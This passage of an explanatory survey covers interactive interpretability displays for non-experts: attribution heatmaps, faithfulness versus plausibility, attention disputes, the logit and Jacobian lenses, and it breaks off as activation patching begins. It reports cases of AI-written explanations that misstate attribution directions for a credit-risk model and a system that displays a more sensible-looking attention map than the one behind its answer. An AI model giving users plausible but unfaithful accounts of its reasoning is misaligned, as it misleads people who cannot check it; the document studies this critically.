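# Interactive displays of model internals and generated explanations for end users

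## How a model's internal state becomes an explanation a person reads

Some tools let *end users* look at what happens inside an AI model, the *subject model*, while it works. End users, such as patients, bank customers and fraud investigators, use a model or are affected by its decisions but have no training in machine-learning research. The software takes numbers from the subject model and draws them as an interactive heatmap, grid, graph or gauge, called the *display*, with a short text beside it about what it means. Usually a second AI model, the *explainer model*, writes that text.

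An end user can rarely check an explanation against the model itself, so it matters a good deal whether the explanation is true of the model or only sounds right. An explanation can be wrong about the model and still sound right more easily than one might expect.

### What there is to look at

Most of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in stages, called layers. Llama-3.1-405B, a larger model in the same family, has 126 layers. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. The activations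 at one position, from the first layer to the last, form what researchers call the residual stream, which can be thought of as a running state that each layer updates. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from the states at earlier positions (never later ones), and another, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and takes the next token from that distribution. It writes a sentence by appending each new token to the input and running again. The conversion happens at every position. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", for example, the model also predicts what follows "The". Chat windows don't show any of this. When Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, the predictions at every position confused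 the students so much that an unplanned discussion took up much of the session.

A classifier can use the same machinery with a different last step that scores a few labels, such as positive and negative, instead of every token in a vocabulary.

### Four steps, and an error at each

Getting from an activation to a belief in someone's head usually takes four steps.

1. Measurement: software records something from the subject model. This may be the activations themselves or an *attribution*, a score for how much one part of the input, or one internal component, contributed to the output.
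2. Display: the software draws the measurements.
3. Wording: an explainer model, or a fill-in template, puts the result into sentences.
4. Interpretation: a person looks at the picture and the text and decides what the model did.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that turns analyses of a language model into written explanations. One of its pages scores how strongly each input token influenced the output of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 and draws the scores as a heatmap. The application sends the heatmap and a summary of the largest scores to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that accepts images, which writes the paragraph the user reads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that skips the drawing and converts an activation directly to text.

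In an invented example, a classifier rates the film review "not bad at all" as positive. Users cannot see the reason, which is that "not bad" appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training. The classifier has no general rule for negation. "At all" counted slightly against the rating because it appeared more often in complaints.

Errors can begin with the scoring method. A method that judges each word on its own could mark "bad" as evidence against the positive rating, as it would be in most reviews, even though it did not have that effect here. A score can also be correct but measure something other than what the user wanted to know. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) examines this problem for models that write text. Each token the model has already written becomes input for the next, so an attribution method may correctly give those tokens high scores.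 A user who wants to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer needs a different map, and the same method produces one for the same model and output when the question changes.

Even if the scores are right, a heatmap that shades words by the size of their scores but omits the plus or minus signs will show "at all" as faint support for the rating when it was faint opposition. Readers look for meaning in any visual feature that varies, but Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models*, point out that in an ordinary word cloud the position, colour and orientation of a word mean nothing.

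Even when the scores and colours are right, the explainer model can misreport them, for example by writing that an emphatic "at all" secured the positive rating. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits an explanation that a language model wrote for a credit-risk system, with the attribution scores in its prompt. The model wrote that the borrower's age, income and plan to take out a venture loan all raised the risk, but all three had negative scores, meaning that they lowered it. Three of the four statements that the audit could check had the direction backwards. This is one case and gives no error rate, but a loan officer who read only the explanation would have had no hint of the problem.

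A reader can also draw the wrong conclusion when the software works correctly. Suppose the text correctly states that "'not' and 'bad' together raised the rating". Many people would conclude that the classifier understands negation and expect it to handle "not good at all". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this inference social attribution, in which people supply the intentions a human would have had. Their example is an invented review of an interesting film about the history of Iran whose only disappointment is that it is short. One component picks words to highlight, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. The first could infer a rating from "Iran", then highlight "disappointed" because that word will lead the predictor to the same rating. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but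 the reader still comes away with the wrong reason for the rating.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of highlights alone could reveal a real system's decisions. They trained a separate classifier on where the highlights fell in IMDb film reviews, without showing it any of the words. It matched one system's decisions 69 per cent of the time and another's 54 per cent, where chance was 50. They note that this does not prove the systems use the pattern. But nothing in the design rules it out.

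### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that much previous work had conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs. A heatmap that highlighted the tag and not the horse would be faithful, but most people would think the heatmap had a bug. The earlier film review example shows how a false explanation can be convincing: "The classifier recognised that 'not' reverses the meaning of 'bad'." A person would explain the rating that way, but the explanation is untrue of this classifier.

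Jacovi and Goldberg think the dangerous explanations are those that are convincing but misrepresent the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually reached its prediction. They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Ratings of how good an explanation seems therefore measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

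An explanation can improve users' performance without reflecting the model's reasons. In one example, a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and so would do better with the heatmap than without it.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers questions about images, points to a region and justifies its answer in a sentence. They showed people the correct answer but not the system's, and asked them to guess whether the system had answered correctly. People guessed right 57.5 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent with one. This gain is useful, but it may not depend on the explanation reflecting what happened inside the system. The system writes its sentence to fit the answer it gave,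 so a person can often spot a wrong answer because the sentence does not fit the correct one.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice. Researchers have proposed several tests, but these do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different working definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a separate quality called utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

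### Accurate about what?

Tools that write text from a display sometimes come with an accuracy figure. The figure may measure how well the text matches the display or how well the display matches the model, and readers can easily confuse the two.

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) formally separates producing a saliency map from describing it in words. An attribution method *e* takes the input words *W* and the model *m* and produces a map of scores *S*, so *e*(*W*, *m*) = *S*. A verbaliser *v* then takes the words and the map and produces the text, so *v*(*W*, *S*) = *S*<sub>V</sub>. Because the verbaliser works only from the words and the map, its text can describe the map accurately even when the map is wrong about the model. Feldhus and colleagues call agreement between text and map "explainer-faithfulness" and treat agreement between map and model as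 a separate matter. The text can also misdescribe the map. For one news item, GPT-3.5, their explainer model, named "group" and "growth" as important words when the map gave them some of the lowest scores.

Eidt and Feldhus report "faithfulness" figures of 87 to 100 per cent for ELIA's various texts. They split each text into claims and checked the claims against the analysis data; for one kind of heatmap, 59 of 68 claims passed. This check doesn't test the analysis data itself, so the figure would be just as high if the heatmap misrepresented OLMo-2 entirely. For evidence about the model, they ran *interventions*, changing something inside the model and watching the output. Disabling the components that another of ELIA's displays marked as important changed the output substantially more than disabling random ones.

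Some systems are designed to display something other than what produced their answer. The system that Park and colleagues built uses one attention map to choose its answer, then computes a second and shows that one with the justification. The second map agrees better with the regions that people marked as evidence. For questions about images, its rank correlation with those regions was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the first map. For photographs of activities, the figures were 0.39 and 0.01. The user therefore sees a map that looks more sensible than the one that produced the answer. An earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), accepts that a model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies.

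### Who the readers are

Researchers mostly want explanations to find faults. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, contrast researchers with lay users, customers and patients. Developers and researchers read explanations mainly while they train a model and want them to be faithful to the model and actionable, while lay users see them once the model is in use and want them to be simple and easy to understand. Biecek and Samek's summary table lists faithfulness only on the developers' side. They present this as a typical pattern with exceptions, but it is an uncomfortable one because lay users are the least able to notice when an explanation is false.

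End users often ask for something other than a view of the model's internals. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build it into products or develop it, and 56 policymakers. End users were more likely than the other groups to care most about whether the output is accurate, while builders were more likely than end users to care about how the system works. Only 28 per cent of end users thought that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders. One of the widest gaps between what end users wanted and what they could find was in signals of how certain the system is. A display of activations helps these users only to the extent that it helps them decide whether to rely on the answer. People subject to a decision have other questions, including why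 the outcome occurred and what could change it (*GFGE*, 2026).

Some end users already know the subject. The analysts in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) investigate money mules, people whose bank accounts move criminals' money. At first, their detection system showed them bar charts of attribution scores, which took a long time to interpret because the labels were the model's variable names. After the developers added written summaries with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows", the analysts reported that they formed a first hypothesis faster. This is decent evidence that text makes a display usable, but it doesn't show whether the text was correct.

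Researchers also have habits that newcomers lack. They repeat an experiment over many prompts before drawing a conclusion, and they learn something even when changing an activation leaves the output the same. Lincroft and colleagues observe that a learner who gets this result cannot tell whether the change had no effect or the tool is broken.

### From pointing at pictures to public tools

Written explanations are older than interactive displays. Park and colleagues trace them to template-based programs, including a medical system from 1975. Their own system, developed between 2016 and 2018, was by their account the first to both justify a decision in words and point to the evidence in an image. It learned its sentences from explanations that people had written. For language models, the Language Interpretability Tool of 2020 put heatmaps, charts and attention graphs in one window, where,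 as Brath and colleagues describe, a selection in one view updates the others. Feldhus and colleagues then used a general-purpose language model to write the explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website started in 2023, now lets users search over 50 million *features* and similar items. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to some recognisable property of the input. Several tools for people outside the field appeared in 2026. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) animates the workings of a transformer step by step for non-technical audiences. ELIA followed in February and PatchLens in November. In May, Anthropic released its activation-to-text method with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, on the grounds that trained researchers were still needed to interpret the output of earlier tools. The company warns that the new explanations can be wrong too, and that they sometimes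 include details that were never in the conversation.

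## Heatmaps of which input words mattered

A common display shades each token of the input text by its attribution score, as ELIA does for prompts to OLMo-2. Heatmaps from different methods look alike, but the methods measure different things, so readers can't interpret the shading without knowing which method produced it.

### Three ways to score a word

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer. *Gradient saliency* measures how steeply the output changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. If *F*(*x*) is the output of interest, such as the probability of the label "positive", and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is one embedding number, the gradient is ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>. Software can compute all the gradients in one backward pass. It then reduces each token's gradients to a single score, for example by adding up their sizes. Many tools multiply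 each gradient by its embedding number before this step.

The effect of a very slight change to an input can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the saliency score for *x* is zero, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. A classifier that is almost certain of its answer tends to be in a flat region like this. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, raise the same objection for models that generate text.

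*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline *x*′, an input meant to carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the real input *x*:

IG<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>] d*α*

Here *α* is the fraction of the path covered. In the plateau example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, software samples the path, usually at 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the scores add up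 to roughly the right total.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with every embedding set to zero, but they concede that this is not a valid input. A different baseline would give different scores that also satisfy completeness. Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

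*Occlusion* needs no calculus. The software removes a token, runs the model again and records how far the output fell.

### "Not bad at all", piece by piece

Suppose the classifier from the earlier film-review example gives "not bad at all" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table shows how that probability changes when pieces of the phrase are removed, with "at all" treated as one piece. All the probabilities are invented.

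| Removed | Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" | Score (fall from 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | not bad at all | 0.90 | |
| "not" | bad at all | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| "bad" | not at all | 0.30 | +0.60 |
| "at all" | not bad | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| "not" and "bad" | at all | 0.45 | +0.45 |

A heatmap of the single-piece scores would show "not" and "bad" in strong green and "at all" in faint red. Each score is correct, but the scores for "not" and "bad" add up to 1.35, which is more than the entire probability, while removing both words together lowers the probability by only 0.45. Occlusion has no completeness property, so its scores can count the same phrase twice, as they do here.

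The last row also shows what each word does without the other. Starting from "at all" at 0.45, adding only "not" lowers the probability to 0.30, and adding only "bad" lowers it to 0.15. Adding both raises it to 0.90, so the words count in the film's favor only when they appear together. The size of this interaction is 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.90. The single-piece scores don't show it, so someone looking at two green words would probably assume that each one helps.

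Heatmaps that score each word by removing it can miss important words when the input repeats itself. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", removing either word may not change the model's rating because the other is enough. Both words then score near zero, even if removing them together would flip the rating. Testing pairs of words would reveal their effect, but a 500-token prompt has 124,750 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more words.

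The 0.15 may also partly reflect how the classifier handles strange input, since reviewers don't write "bad at all". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: the scores must predict the effects of real changes to the input, and those changes must resemble the model's training data. Gradients fail the first condition, and removing words usually fails the second.

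In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score a prompt token by treating it as unknown instead of deleting it. They average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one there. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability given the full prompt divided by its probability given the prompt with that token unknown.

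### From scores to colours

A classifier makes one prediction, so one shaded copy of the input is enough. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, so the full result is a grid with one row per output token and one column per input token. Sundararajan and colleagues drew such a grid for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. In the row for "und", most of the weight was on "and", and in the row for "morgen", it was on "morning".

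Grids soon become too large to read. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an open-source Python library for language models hosted on the Hugging Face platform, shows one row at a time. The user clicks an output word, and the display shades the text that influenced it. In one demonstration with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the prompt is half a sentence praising open-source interpretability libraries. The other half, "but, for HF language models, it is even better", counts as the output. Clicking "models" shades "language" most strongly. That word is also in the output, so a user who wants to know which prompt words mattered learns little from this row.

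A prompt word can also influence a later output word indirectly, through the output words before it, and a single row doesn't show this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the rows into a graph to include these indirect effects. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graph did better than single rows in all 40 deletion tests on two question sets, by 11 per cent on average.

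Interpreto offers ten scoring methods, four that alter the input and six that use gradients. Most take seconds on a graphics processor. Running them requires some programming, but anyone can browse precomputed examples for six models on a public website. For classifiers, the site can show every class side by side. In the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", the word "thrilled" contributes most to the label "joy".

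Turning numbers into colours loses information. Suppose the highest score in one row is 0.60 and the highest in the next is 0.006. If the software scales each row to its own maximum, both rows get an equally dark cell, and the user can't see that almost nothing mattered for the second word. If it uses one scale for the whole grid, a single extreme score can make every other cell look pale. Rescaling also hides completeness, because users can't add up the scores from their colours.

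Software also usually adds scores together before drawing them. Interpreto shows whole words by default because word fragments are hard to interpret. But if one half of a word scores +0.30 and the other −0.30, their sum is zero and the word looks irrelevant. Averaging over a long passage has a similar effect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found this in a related task, tracing a model's answer to the training documents behind it. The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and averaging over the whole document hid it. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

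### Where, but not what or why

The film-review classifier has no general rule for negation, but a classifier with one could produce the same probabilities as in the table. Occlusion uses only the outputs, so both classifiers would get the same heatmap for this review. An explainer model that received only the heatmap couldn't distinguish the two classifiers.

A heatmap shows which input words the model was sensitive to, but not what it computed from them or why it learned to do so. Sundararajan and colleagues state that their method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic of the network. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) observe in *SketchXplain* that users of image heatmaps may likewise know which region to look at without understanding why it is relevant.

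*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) includes a real review that contains the phrase "very little positive" and that the model rated negative. Several attribution methods tended to highlight "positive" or a word near it and could miss the phrase as a whole. A reader who sees "positive" highlighted as a reason for a negative rating may well conclude that the model or the heatmap is broken.

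A heatmap can also look sensible while failing to reveal a fault. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer investigates wrong answers from an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look reasonable, but the errors occur because two data sources numbered the emotions differently, which no heatmap of the input would show.

### Two older disputes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular heatmaps barely depended on the model. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. A heatmap that stays the same throughout can't be showing anything the classifier learned.

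Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps changed when a classifier's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced almost unchanged maps even when every weight was random, while plain gradient maps changed, as they should. The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the colours distinguished positive from negative values. Without signs, the maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. With signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. A display without signs could therefore make a randomised classifier look much like a working one. Even an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produced images similar to some of the heatmaps.

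Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. Researchers still use the test but measure similarity more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure because Binder and colleagues had shown that traces of the input survive randomisation and can keep its scores deceptively high. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map can still be wrong about how they were used.

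The other dispute was about attention. For each position, an attention component assigns weights to other positions, and the weights add up to one. They are convenient to draw as a heatmap because the model already computes them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with other measures of word importance in recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion, was about 0.30.

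Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative review, the highest weight was on "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01. They argued that if both heatmaps fit the same prediction, neither explains it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not this argument. Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative weights by hand, separately for each review, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the originals' predictions while weighting words differently. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They also passed weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On IMDb, this model had an F1 score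 (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, though, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

They argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". That is a fair reading of the 2019 evidence, but it gives tool designers little justification for shading words by attention alone. In a transformer, information also flows through the residual stream and the multilayer perceptrons, which attention weights leave out. Serrano and Smith found that multiplying attention by its gradient predicts word importance better, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria,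 Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mostly language and vision-language models, and found that attention was still the most common basis for explanations.

### Results on current language models

Huang and Chan compared eight methods of scoring input words against random scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. One test keeps the high-scoring words and checks that the output stays similar, and another removes them and checks that the output changes. They first found a flaw in an existing version of these tests, which kept more text for methods whose scores were larger overall. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 tokens for random scores and 18 for integrated gradients, so random scores did better on the keeping test, 0.132 to 0.089.

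Huang and Chan then adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same amount of text. Averaged over five datasets, all eight methods now beat random scores at keeping the right words, with no clear winner. They did worse at removing the right words. On one model, attention and two other methods fell below random. On the other, gradient saliency fell below random and integrated gradients tied with it at 0.499. Huang and Chan's new method came first on both models, but scored only 0.520 on one of them.

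Huang and Chan's results are least encouraging for the few darkest words in a heatmap, which most people look at. The methods did better than random selection only when more than about half of the text was kept. They can't tell whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words wrongly.

An incomplete heatmap can also score well on a masking test. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that on hate-speech posts, integrated gradients concentrates on a few openly toxic words and overlooks the context that gives a post its meaning. The method still scores well because masking those few words sharply lowers the classifier's accuracy. Scores also vary by task. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the combined masking score for integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about 62 for reading comprehension and 11 for film-review sentiment, although some of that gap may come from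 the tasks themselves.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, doubt that better tests will identify one best attribution method. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two heatmaps is correct is usually the wrong question, because each rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a word to be absent. They want every published heatmap to include those assumptions.

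Poché and colleagues likewise advise users to run several methods and compare them, and Interpreto includes two deletion-style tests for doing so. Developers can follow this advice, but a bank customer or a patient normally sees one heatmap, from a method somebody else chose, and cannot tell that another method would have shaded different words.

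## Reading layers as words and testing them by swapping activations

Two research techniques examine what happens between the prompt and the answer, which heatmaps of the input don't show. One translates the activation at each layer into words. The other copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changes. Researchers developed both for people who write code, but anyone with a browser can now try them on public websites.

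### The logit lens

A transformer normally converts its running state into token probabilities after the last layer. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

logit lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output. The output matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the rescaled activation, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the display shows the most probable tokens. The model would rank these tokens highest if the remaining layers changed nothing.

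*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, runs the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Completing the sentence takes two steps, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs, and the upper layers seem to show traces of both.

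The logit lens applies the output matrix to every layer, so it can give the wrong word for a layer that stores information in a different form from the last one. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and the output matrix's row for "Rome" is (2, 0) and its row for "Paris" is (0, 2). An early layer keeps its evidence for Rome in the second number, and later layers exchange the two numbers before the output. For a prompt about the Colosseum, the early activation is (0.2, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 0.4 and "Paris" a score of 2, so the cell reads "Paris" although the model will answer "Rome".

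Real models have similar problems. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Even a sensible reading can mislead because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and the model may depend on information that never reaches the top of any list.

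### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that stands in for all the layers still to come:

Jacobian lens(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>))

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>*L*,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> over prompts, positions *t* and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

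The fraction measures how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the state after the last layer, *L*, at the same position or a later one. In the invented model, *J* exchanges the two numbers, turning (0.2, 1) into (1, 0.2), and the top token becomes "Rome". If *J* left every activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens.

Software has to compute the matrices once for each model, and each reading then takes only one more multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over about 1,000 prompts, but ten would have worked almost as well, according to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation.

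The logit lens estimates the next token, while the J-lens averages over many prompts and later positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the J-lens's top tokens are therefore those an activation tends to make the model say at some point, across many contexts. The review gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is very unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear later. On the original paper's tests, versions of the J-lens that count only the next token do just slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from looking further ahead.

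An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. It tends to show the answer and skip the intermediate steps. According to the review, activations about basketball usually occur alongside other ideas that later layers will compute, and a translation trained to predict the output picks those up too. The Jacobian stays closer to what the activation already contains because it measures the effect of a very small change, and later layers can add little to that.

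On the spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

Neuronpedia added the lens to its website the same month, alongside a chat. In its demonstration, a user asks Qwen, an open chat model, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any steps, and the display lists "spiders" first. Users can also swap one word for another in chosen layers and see whether the answer changes. Swaps are easy to overdo on smaller models, where Neuronpedia found they needed fewer layers. By 10 July the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. An October post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version called the J++ Lens.

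Neuronpedia introduces the idea with a person who thinks about a dog while saying "cat", and presents the lens as a view of the AI's "hidden thinking". Newcomers can follow this comparison easily, but it encourages them to treat the list as a transcript of that thinking. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' own experiments, summarised in *J-Space*, show why that would be a mistake.

In these experiments, each vocabulary token has its own direction in activation space, and the researchers swap an activation's components along two of these directions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8 to 6, so the model was using what the readout showed. The researchers also gave Claude a passage in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when Claude had to continue the passage and when it had to name an author who wrote in that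 language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish. A user who saw "Spanish" in the display could not have known that it mattered for naming the author but not for continuing the passage.

Swaps often fail as well. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries in prompts that asked for facts such as a capital, language or continent. The model gave the answer that fitted the new country in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

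The J-lens has other limits that a list of words doesn't reveal. It can only show concepts that fit in a single token, and it works best after the first third of the layers and before the last few, as *U-Space* (2026) notes. The words also account for little of what is in an activation. In the middle layers, the strongest 25 or so explain at most about 10 per cent more of the variation than random directions would. Much of the rest relates to syntax and other routine processing. The lens's matrix can also be fitted to a slightly different version of the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used Neuronpedia's ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama models but recomputed the one for Gemma, because Neuronpedia had fitted it to the base model and the experiment used the chat version.

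According to the review, the lens probably misses some concepts and shows others that aren't there. The review recommends it for forming hypotheses about a model but expresses more doubt about using it to confirm them. A reader's comment under the review supports this. The commenter used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens did not find hidden behaviour where there was none, but its score of 0.746 did not beat a simple word-counting method's 0.690 by the margin the commenter had set in advance.

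### Does the newer lens beat the older one?

The evidence is mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens found words that the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva-7B represented but did not output. The J-lens found slightly more at every depth. Its largest lead was in the later-middle layers, where it detected such words in 25 prompts and the logit lens detected them in 21.

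An independent test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got the opposite result. The tester used 60 prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 would choose next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The J-lens did better at the remaining layer, where the typical ranks were 221 and 220. Refitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

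This is weaker evidence than the score suggests, because the J-lens is not meant to find the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading its output as a next-token prediction. But the J-lens also lost when the tester looked up to five tokens ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Neither measure covers unspoken steps such as "spider", which are the main reason to use the J-lens. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The outside reviewer and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the original findings on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B. The J-lens is probably better than the logit lens for large recent models, but there is little reason to adopt it in a teaching tool that runs GPT-2.

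PatchLens, a tool by Lincroft and colleagues, uses the plain logit lens even on large models. A fitted lens would have to be prepared for each model the tool offers. It would also add a step that the model never performs, and users would need that step explained before they could read a cell.

### Three runs of a model

A word in a cell may be something the model never uses. *Activation patching* tests this by changing the activation. It takes two prompts that differ as little as possible and three runs:

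1. In the source run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software stores the activations.
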